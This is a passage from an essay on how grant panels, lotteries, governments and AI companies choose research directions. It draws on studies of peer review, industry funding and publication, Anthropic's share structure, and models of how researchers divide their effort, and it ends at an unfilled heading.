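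CIFAR's decision is a good argument for backing people, though a weaker one than it looks. The programme is famous because it succeeded, and similar groups may have produced nothing. Its members also had university posts and other grants, so they might have continued without it. But the programme was cheap, so CIFAR could support an unfashionable subject without defending a billion-dollar plan, and failure would have embarrassed hardly anyone.

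### What studies of grant review have found

Each of these histories is a single case, and much of the systematic evidence about grants comes from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds fewer than one application in six. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that between a third and a half of researchers whose proposals fail give up that line of work. A panel that wrongly rejects a proposal can therefore end a research direction, at least for the person who proposed it.

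Boudreau and colleagues tested panels in a real competition for medical research funding at an American university. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or how others had scored it. To measure novelty, the team took the standard subject terms describing each proposal and calculated what share of the possible pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

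A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored worse. In a linear estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a scale from 1 to 10, with other characteristics held equal. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, which matters mainly for proposals near the funding cutoff.

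Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but could not assign novelty, so they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder might want to support some of them in the hope of a rare large success. The study also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. They may have seen more of the faults in familiar work. A field could still lose money to neighbouring fields if its own specialists review its proposals while outsiders review the others.

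The best-known evidence in favour of panels is Li and Agha's analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations. So the panels learned something from the proposals that they could not have got from a CV. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall then looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything else. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 led to no citations.

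These findings are compatible. In the second analysis, grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point their scores worsened. A grant at the 5th percentile would therefore get 96 more citations than one at the 15th, a large difference when the median was about 128. But individual grants varied so widely that this average was little help in predicting which would be highly cited. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Scores are useful to a funder that makes thousands of choices, even though they are a poor way to choose between two good proposals.

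Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they cannot show what happened to good ideas it rejected. They also measure success largely by citations, which come from the same community as the reviewers and can reflect the same mistaken tastes.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared project grants with funding for individual researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints researchers for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. Those it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source. NIH's standard grants last three to five years and pay for a specific project, and its panels often want preliminary results first. Azoulay and colleagues matched the institute's researchers with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

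The institute's researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier paper, as one would expect if they took more risks. But the institute did not choose people at random and may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work. An appointment also brings money and prestige, which attract students and citations. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite would work as well on a larger scale.

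The institute's first review is lenient, and its second is much more sensitive to performance. A researcher can therefore survive an early failure but has to produce something eventually. ARPA's grantees in the 1960s had similar freedom but no comparable review, so the study does not vindicate Licklider's way of working.

Researchers with project grants sometimes have more freedom than the terms suggest. In 1980 NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects that the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on it anyway, though he would have lost his funding if it had failed. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He won a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007.

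Some of this probably applies to AI. Reviewers in any field have to judge unfamiliar ideas from a few pages, so they are likely to penalize very novel proposals. The size of the penalty could be quite different in AI, because medicine has a long literature and a standard vocabulary, while in a young part of AI nearly every proposal combines terms for the first time. Requiring preliminary results does less harm when a student can get some in a week on a borrowed computer, but more when an idea only works in very large models, because the applicant cannot test it without the grant.

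### Drawing lots among good proposals

Since scores are a poor guide to which good proposal is better, Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers only identify the top 20%, and that the agency choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 10. Under a ranking, an unusual idea in 15th place gets nothing. If the funder draws lots among the best 20, the idea has an even chance. An idea in 25th place loses either way, so a lottery helps only with ideas that reviewers dislike mildly. In a simulation by Smaldino and colleagues, excluding only the worst applicants removed many false findings, which suggests that the lottery could include more proposals.

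The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers cannot separate proposals near the cutoff. The Swiss rule still relies on ranking for the top proposals, where it is most informative. In Fang and colleagues' data, the grants with the best scores, at the 2nd percentile or better, earned significantly more citations than the rest.

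When officials award grants by lottery, nobody can accuse them of favouritism in the draw, and a failed project reflects badly only on the threshold for entering it. But officials also have less reason to learn which proposals were good. A lottery does make it easier to learn what grants achieve, because the winners and losers differ only by luck. If a funder follows both groups for ten years, any large difference between them shows the effect of the grants. The comparison between the Howard Hughes institute and NIH could not isolate that effect, because the institute selected its researchers deliberately. Even a long lottery trial would only cover proposals that passed the first review.

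### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science while expecting total federal research funding to fall in 2027. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. The official aim is to build the world's leading system for AI-assisted science as part of the Genesis Mission, a programme meant to secure American dominance in AI.

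If these agencies have less to spend and must reserve some of it for AI, other subjects will probably lose money even though no research results have counted against them. A chemist whose proposal doesn't involve AI has a reason to add some. The student may gain less than the headline suggests, because the programme is mainly for using AI in other sciences. A new way to train language models would have to qualify as a tool for those sciences. The spending may still be justified, because researchers have used AI to make real discoveries, which is better evidence than Kahn had in 1983.

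Members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up. He said he did not know the details. A delay like this can end a project without anyone judging the research, because a laboratory that cannot pay its students loses them.

The administration has also proposed letting political appointees choose which grant applications get federal money, a decision that now rests largely on peer review. Kratsios argued that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected. Boudreau and colleagues' results give some support to the complaint that panels discourage unusual work, but they are not evidence that appointees would choose better. ARPA's managers also had wide discretion,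 but most came from computer research and knew the people they were funding. An appointee would answer to the administration, and would have good reason to avoid even promising projects that might embarrass it.

Britain has tried to make it safer for officials to fund research that might fail. Parliament modelled the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) partly on DARPA and gave it an initial £800 million. The agency hires programme directors to choose research directions, and one of its early programmes sought mathematical guarantees that AI systems would behave safely. The 2022 law that created ARIA lets it give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, so directors whose programmes fail can cite the law in their defence. The law also protects the agency from abolition for ten years. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information requests, which will make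 it harder for outsiders to find out why a programme failed.

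## How companies and investors choose research directions

Companies rarely have to justify a research project to a panel or a parliament, but they do have to pay for it from sales or investors' money. This exposes them over time to market selection, which can end a single project or a whole firm.

The more money a company can spare, the less the market determines which research it pursues. A start-up with a year's cash has to show results within the year, while a company with a very profitable product can fund a laboratory that earns nothing for a decade, if its managers want one.

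If the student studying ordered training text takes a job at an AI company, her manager can move her to another project. If she finishes the study, the company can decide whether she may publish it. If she stays at her university, a company can still affect her career by donating computer time, and it has more reason to do so if her way of measuring success makes its products look good.

### How much companies spend and produce

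In 2010, companies built about one in nine of the largest AI models. That share changed quickly, according to figures from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported by Brookings.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Newly hired AI PhDs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
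| Papers at ten top conferences (with at least one industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies still build nearly all the prominent models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for record scores, citations or historical importance, so the count is a poor measure of academic work on small models.

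Companies are much less dominant in published research. They produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while universities produced 68.1%. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Papers that companies wrote with universities are counted separately, which is how Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 in 2024.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have greatly increased their capital spending. *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February 2026 they forecast a total of about $650 billion for the year, mostly for data centres and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October forecasts at $720–740 billion. At that rate, about $2 billion a day, the companies would spend as much in two and a half days as the $5 billion the White House pledged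 for AI in science.

This spending covers data centres that serve paying customers as well as researchers, who need the same machines. The student might wait a year for a grant to pay for her larger experiments, while a company that already owns the processors can start experiments of that size as soon as a manager agrees.

Investors do not always welcome the spending. When Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft announced on 29 April 2026 that they would spend billions more, Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's fell more than 6%, and Microsoft's hardly moved. Share prices react to many things, but investors apparently had more faith in Alphabet's plans than in Meta's.

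### Deciding what staff work on

Companies that hire most of a field's new PhDs can change the field through the work they assign them. The share of new AI PhDs hired by companies rose to nearly 70%, while the share in the life sciences over the same period was only about 30% to 40%. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind these figures, says in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that AI work is harder to divide between universities and companies. He explains that university scientists can identify a promising drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to industry, but each new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which belongs to the company. Likewise, the student can test ordered text on small models at a university, but to learn whether it helps a leading model, she would need the cooperation of a company that trains one.

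DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is probably the best argument for letting companies choose research directions. Google spent about $1.5 billion on it in 2019, according to Brookings. All US government agencies outside the Defense Department together allocated the same amount to academic AI research in 2021. DeepMind had little to sell for years. Its researchers built programs that played Atari games and Go, and from 2016 they worked on AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold clearly won a contest to predict protein shapes that the entrants had not seen, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A short project grant like those NIH awards would have suited this work poorly, but Google could afford to wait for results because its advertising business made so much money.

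A company can also withdraw this freedom. In 2026 DeepMind reassigned AlphaFold authors to other work and lost staff. The reason for the reassignments is hard to judge from outside. AlphaFold had already achieved its main aim, so DeepMind may have thought that its authors could accomplish more on other projects. If they had to leave promising work because the company needed a more competitive product, that would be evidence of market selection. University scientists also change subjects when their grants run out, but they can apply to another funder and keep their jobs.

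Another point in companies' favour is that customers reject products that don't work. Thompson says industry's lead in AI research "isn't something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products. Companies have also given away some of their tools. University researchers now build their own models with PyTorch, which Meta developed, and TensorFlow, which Google developed.

But customers can reject a product only for faults they notice. People will soon abandon a chatbot that gives them bad recipes. If a chatbot gradually makes pupils worse at writing, though, they have no way to tell how well they would have written without it. A long study would find out, but competition gives a company little reason to pay for one.

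### Deciding what staff may publish

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The paper did a great deal for the field, but it also helped Google's rival OpenAI build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's business. In the short run, a company does best if it reads its rivals' papers and withholds its own. Over a longer period, this secrecy may make it harder to hire and keep good researchers, because many of them want to publish and can work elsewhere.

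In April 2025 Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had made publishing harder. Researchers needed more approvals, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Former staff also described an unpublished paper that would have compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with its rivals. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish under the new rules.

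Six months is a short time in most sciences, but in AI it could be most of a paper's useful life, which Chen and colleagues estimated at under seven months for much of the field. But a company that could not protect its results at all might decide not to fund the research.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate, and checking the published papers for errors won't reveal it. Suppose a company's economists finish 20 studies of different occupations. Ten find that AI is reducing employment and ten find no harm. If the company publishes nine of the reassuring studies and three of the worrying ones, 75% of the published studies will be reassuring, compared with 50% of all the studies.

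In December 2025, Zeff reported in *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as study problems. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research. Both accounts could be true, since a team can publish more papers overall while leaving out the most uncomfortable ones. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without a list of the studies the team started.

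A public register of studies would let others see which ones never produced a paper. Medical researchers already record clinical trials before they begin for this reason. Companies would probably resist registering research on new products, but a study of AI's effect on employment reveals few trade secrets.

Companies are withholding more of the technical detail that other researchers need to repeat their work. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open training code as had unreleased training code. Secrecy can prevent misuse as well as protect profits, but in either case outside researchers cannot tell whether a company has already tried their idea and found that it failed.

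### Funding researchers whose methods suit the company

A company can influence a field without employing its researchers or stopping them from publishing. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so many cardiologists expected that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse. His group tested whether patients survived, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

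Drug companies preferred to fund researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found a risk of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who had recommended his methods before companies funded him, kept his funding. Company-funded researchers published more, and later wrote textbooks and advised the government's drug regulator. The quick measure became standard, even among researchers without company funding. A large trial eventually found that the drugs increased deaths.

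Holman and Bruner suspected that some readers would still attribute this to unconscious bias, so they built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment.

Twenty researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is better, succeeding 50% of the time against 45% for the drug. In each round, every researcher treats E patients in the way she thinks works better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those that colleagues share with her. E starts between 50 and 100 and differs from person to person.

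The researchers in the simulation use different methods, so they see different success rates for the same treatment. For example, a method that counts a steadier heartbeat as a success could make the drug look better than it is. The simulation draws each researcher's rates from bell curves centred on the true rates, and researchers never change their methods.

Occasionally one of them leaves, with a chance of 2% per round. Her replacement starts with random beliefs and learns her method from someone already in the field. The chance that she learns it from colleague k is

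E_k / ΣE,

where ΣE is the number of patients that all her colleagues treat in a round. Researchers who do more studies therefore train more successors.

The company funds researcher i if

d_i > 0.45 + T,

where d_i is the drug's success rate under her method. In the main simulations T is 0.03, so she gets money if her method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The money lets her treat F more patients per round and has no other effect.

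Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, each treats 75 patients, and five use methods that the company likes. Without company money, the newcomer has a 5 in 19 chance, or 26%, of learning one of those methods. If the company funds 20 extra patients for each of the five (F = 20), the chance rises to 31%. If F is 100, the five treat 875 of the 1,925 patients, and the chance is 45%. A newcomer who learns such a method gets funding too, so the next newcomer is even more likely to learn one. The funded researchers also supply a growing share of the evidence that everyone else uses to form an opinion.

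In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the researchers much less likely to agree on the better treatment, and larger amounts made agreement less likely still. The company needs a variety of methods to choose from, because if everyone used the same accurate method, the drug would appear to work 45% of the time and nobody would qualify for money. In this model, diversity was harmful even without a company, although it usually seems to protect against shared mistakes. It was harmful because more researchers had methods that favoured the worse treatment.

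A public funder can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added an agency to their model that funded every researcher who treated more than 75 patients per round. Someone who treats 60 patients with her own resources and 20 with the company's would qualify. A colleague who also treats 60 with her own resources but has no company money would not, so the agency gives more to the people the company has already chosen. When the agency ignored company-funded work, its grants made the field significantly more accurate. In practice, an agency would have to know who had paid for each study, and some researchers don't disclose this. A lottery among competent applicants would need less information, because extra publications wouldn't improve anyone's chances in the draw.

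The simulated company unrealistically knows exactly how much each method overstates the drug's benefits. A real company has to guess from a researcher's earlier papers, although this was probably easy for the heart drugs. The simulation also leaves out competitors, which might each fund researchers who favour that company's products, so that the biases partly cancel out. But all the makers of heart drugs benefited from a quick measure that made such drugs look effective. Real researchers, unlike the simulated ones, can also question their own methods, and several who had taken company money helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger.

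Something similar could happen with AI tutors. Suppose some researchers judge a tutor by a quiz straight after the lesson, and others by an exam a year later. If pupils do well on the quiz but soon forget what they learned, companies that sell tutors have a reason to give computing power and free access to the researchers who use quizzes. Those researchers would also publish sooner, and hiring committees would reward them for it. Because this could happen without anyone changing a result, detecting it would require checking which methods researchers used before any company funded them.

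### Company money at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is the largest recent study of company funding in AI research. It measures citations for 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, not including NeurIPS, and identifies each paper's funders from its acknowledgements.

The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder and may not mention gifts of data or computing power. The share of papers with industry authors is much higher. Ahmed and colleagues put it at 38% for 2020, in a different set of conferences. Company employees often write papers without listing their employer as a funder.

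Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving away from conferences because they can reach readers faster and more cheaply by other means. Meta released the report on its LLaMA model as a preprint, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website. If so, companies' share of conference papers can fall without their losing influence, but reviewers see less of their work before other researchers start to build on it. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention cost-cutting after the pandemic as a possible reason for the two years of decline.

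Papers with company funding had about twice as many citations as those with public or charitable funding, judged by the median.

| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the work they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public bodies and charities | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

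The study also reports a larger gap in the share of papers with a high impact, which was 12% for company-funded papers, 4% for those with other funding and 2% for those with none. The medians are a fairer comparison, because the threshold for high impact differed between groups. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact. A publicly funded paper needed 893, because that group was larger and had a higher h-index.

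Money may well help researchers do better or more visible work. Companies may also choose people who are already well known, or topics that are already popular. They also pay for software, and thousands of researchers cite the PyTorch paper simply because they use PyTorch. The overall correlation between type of funding and citations was weak, at 0.133, so type of funding is associated with less than 2% of the variation in citations (0.133 squared).

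The study found only a small effect of the kind that worries critics, who fear that company funding creates a closed circle. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than papers in general cited them. The difference was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded ones. Company-funded papers cited work that was, on average, only about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited, and it covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. If companies are changing what AI researchers believe, citation counts are unlikely to reveal it, since a paper that uses a flattering method can cite the same work as one that doesn't.

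### What Anthropic's share structure can protect

Some companies try to limit what investors can demand of their research. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. The seven co-founders own a separate company whose single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of this voting power.

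If Anthropic's new shareholders wanted it to close its interpretability team because the team earned nothing, they could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders. In most companies, shareholders could try to replace the directors. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that Anthropic's arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a very small group.

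Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also has voting control of his company. Meta's shares fell in April, but by October it had raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion, from $115 billion in January. Voting control may have made that easier. But Amazon, whose founder has no such control, also raised its forecast this year, so expected profits could explain both decisions. Voting control also doesn't favour any particular kind of research. It let Zuckerberg spend more on data centres, and another founder could use it to close a safety team that shareholders wanted to keep.

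Anthropic has to pay for computing power no matter who holds voting control. Its filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The share sale raised about another $117 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Together, the cash on hand and the new money come to $248 billion, enough for about 60% of the leases or 31% of the larger total. The payments are spread over years, but most of the rest will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

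Anthropic's share price will matter if the company wants to raise more money by selling shares. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, and at that price it would have to issue about 112 million of them to raise $10 billion. At half that price it would have to issue about 225 million, which would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. The founders would keep their votes, but employees who hold shares would lose money and might leave for a rival. A manager who worries about this has a reason to prefer research that impresses investors, although no investor can order her to choose it.

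Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic through contracts. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Neither company can outvote the founders, but Anthropic would struggle to pursue research that needed a lot of computing if its suppliers and lenders had lost confidence in its ability to pay.

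The greatest pressure may come from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The founders can vote against this research, but by the company's own account, Anthropic would then fall behind. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

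The founders' control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust would then have more power, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for ordinary good governance and doubts that it is designed to protect AI safety. While the founders keep control, he says, they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. These employees own stock, so they would have money at stake in deciding whether to help overrule it.

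## When concentration on one approach helps and when it harms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are rivals, but all three build large neural networks, as do most university AI researchers. Koch and Peterson call such a field a monoculture, because nearly all the work follows one approach and is judged by one standard. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop can produce very large harvests but also puts the whole harvest at risk from one disease. AI researchers who share an approach can use each other's software and build on each other's results, but if that approach stops improving, few will know how to use another.

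### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that an experiment by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 raised the probability of his new theory from 49% to 51%, just ahead of the older phlogiston theory. If every chemist had worked on the more probable theory, all of them would have switched to Lavoisier's at once. Each would have behaved reasonably, but nobody would have been left working on a theory that was almost as likely to be right. A community can be better off with a few stubborn members. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and the idea turned out to be right.

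Kitcher argued that ambition can have the same effect as stubbornness. Suppose ten research groups want to solve a problem and can use method A or method B. If n groups work on a method, its chance of success is

P_A(n) = 0.8(1 − 0.5^n) for A, and

P_B(n) = 0.4(1 − 0.5^n) for B.

Suppose ten research groups each choose between two methods, A and B. The first group on a method provides half of the method's maximum chance of success, and each additional group adds half of what remains. With equal numbers of groups, A is always twice as likely to succeed as B. If all ten choose A, the chance that something works is 80%. But the tenth group adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, while it would have a 20% chance of success as the only group on B.

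Now suppose that a method earns one unit of credit if it works, and that the groups using it share the credit equally. The table assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Groups on A and B | Expected credit per group on A | Expected credit per group on B | Chance that something works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.080 | – | 79.9% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 83.9% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 85.8% |
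| 7 and 3 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 86.6% |
| 6 and 4 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 86.7% |

The first group to leave method A for method B raises its expected credit from 0.080 to 0.200. Two more gain by following it. A fourth would drop from 0.113 to 0.094, so it stays, leaving seven groups on A and three on B. The chance that at least one method works is then about 87%, almost exactly the best that any division of the ten groups could achieve. The three groups only had to notice that A was crowded to have a reason to switch, even if they didn't care about the community or believe that B was the better method.

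Kitcher's own version assumes that at most one method can work, but it leads to a similar result. If the methods' chances of success with unlimited effort are p₁ and p₂, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of the N researchers end up working on the more promising one, which here would be 6.7 out of ten.

A rule that gives credit only for the current best score undoes this. If A holds the record on the field's benchmark, B earns no credit, the three groups go back to A, and the chance of success falls to 80%. A milder rule might also give credit for B if it overtook A before the groups' grants ran out. If f is the probability that a success with B would come in time, a lone group on B expects 0.2f units of credit, compared with 0.08 on A, so no group will be the first to leave A unless f is at least 40%. If B needs ten years to catch up and the grants last three, f is zero and no group will switch.

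Competition can also fail without such a rule. Kitcher considered methods that achieve very little until enough people work on them. If B were useless with fewer than three groups, a single group that switched from A to B would earn nothing. All ten would therefore stay with A, even though three that moved together could each expect 0.117 units. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head powerful enough to move a whole staff at once. A funder can also bring enough people together, as CIFAR did for neural networks in 2004. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that how researchers divide up depends on institutions as well as competition.

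### Agreeing too soon

The ten groups know each method's chances, but real researchers have to learn them by trying. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests models of this learning that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know the new drug's success rate. They learn from their own results and their contacts', as in Holman and Bruner's simulation of heart drugs, but here there is no company and everyone measures accurately.

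Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If an unlucky run of results persuades all of them to return to the old one, they stop collecting evidence and never find out they were wrong. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who shared results with everyone agreed faster than doctors who heard only from two neighbours, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong drug, because bad luck in one clinic changed everybody's mind at once.

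Bad luck is common when the drugs are so similar. A doctor who tried the new drug on 1,000 patients would cure fewer than 500 of them about 46% of the time, and would then wrongly conclude it was worse. If the new drug worked 55% of the time, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with success rates for the better drug from 50.1% to 70%, communities of 4 to 100 doctors, and up to 6,000 patients per doctor in each round. Limited communication helped only when the community and the samples were small and the drugs were nearly equal. Otherwise it only slowed the doctors down.

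Most of AI research has so many people that one group's disappointing result is unlikely to make everyone else drop an idea. This is more plausible among the few companies that can train the largest models, because each can afford only a few experiments at full size. If so, the secrecy that makes their work hard to check may have a small benefit, since the others won't drop an idea because of a result they never see. Secrecy may also lead them to waste money repeating each other's failures.

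Disagreement is useful only for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the mechanisms that keep researchers working on several approaches can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. For example, doctors who never stopped testing two drugs against each other would keep giving half their patients the worse one.

AI advice could make researchers agree sooner. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams making a series of yes-or-no decisions about their methods, where the value of one decision can depend on the others. A team can change a decision in its own specialty, copy a more successful colleague, or ask an AI system. When the AI gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if teams used it moderately and the decisions it advised on depended little on the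 others. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions. Nobody has measured whether real AI advisers have these effects on a scientific field.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Agreement on an approach is much harder to reverse when the approach improves as more people use it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. If more drivers happen to choose one side, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone drives on it.

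Arthur's main model works in much the same way, and it can describe laboratories choosing a research approach. Suppose half of them are naturally suited to approach A and half to approach B. They choose one at a time, in random order, and never change their minds. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers that have already chosen each approach. Every user adds software, trained students and practical advice, so a laboratory suited to B gets

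10 + n_A from approach A, and

20 + n_B from approach B.

For a laboratory suited to A, the 10 and the 20 change places. At first each laboratory chooses the approach that suits it, so the lead shifts at random. But once 11 more laboratories have chosen A than B, even a laboratory suited to B gets more from A, so every later one chooses A. On average, one approach gets this far ahead after about 120 choices. Neither approach is better in this example, and each is equally likely to win.

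Lock-in occurs when an early lead makes an approach hard to leave, even if another would have been better. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) mention nuclear power as an example in *A narrowing of AI research?*. Early military demand favoured reactors cooled by ordinary water, and that design stayed dominant although it was less suitable for civilian use.

The model also gives a funder who wants to preserve B a reason to act early. When A is 11 ahead, a laboratory suited to B needs a grant worth just over one unit to choose B. When A is 30 ahead, it needs more than 20, and a smaller grant has no effect. Real lock-in is usually weaker than in the model, because laboratories can switch and even popular approaches run out of easy improvements, so a neglected rival has time to catch up.

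Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks benefited in this way from graphics chips, which were designed for video games and film effects but do many calculations at once, as training a neural network requires. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that these chips could greatly speed up training. According to Koch and Peterson, rival methods could not make as much use of the chips or of very large datasets.

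Chip makers then designed new products for the winners. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, notes on its blog that modern chips are exceptionally good at the large matrix multiplications in neural networks, and that an idea that needs a different kind of computation is "at best a high-risk long shot". Hooker warns that the more specialised chips become, the more it costs to try anything unusual.

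An engineer who picks an idea because it runs well on cheap chips isn't making a mistake, since that idea is cheaper to use. The hardware lottery does harm only if a rival approach would have done better on chips designed for it. To find out, someone would have to pay for those chips before knowing whether the approach was worth the expense. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say what would have happened with different hardware.

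### Whether AI research has narrowed

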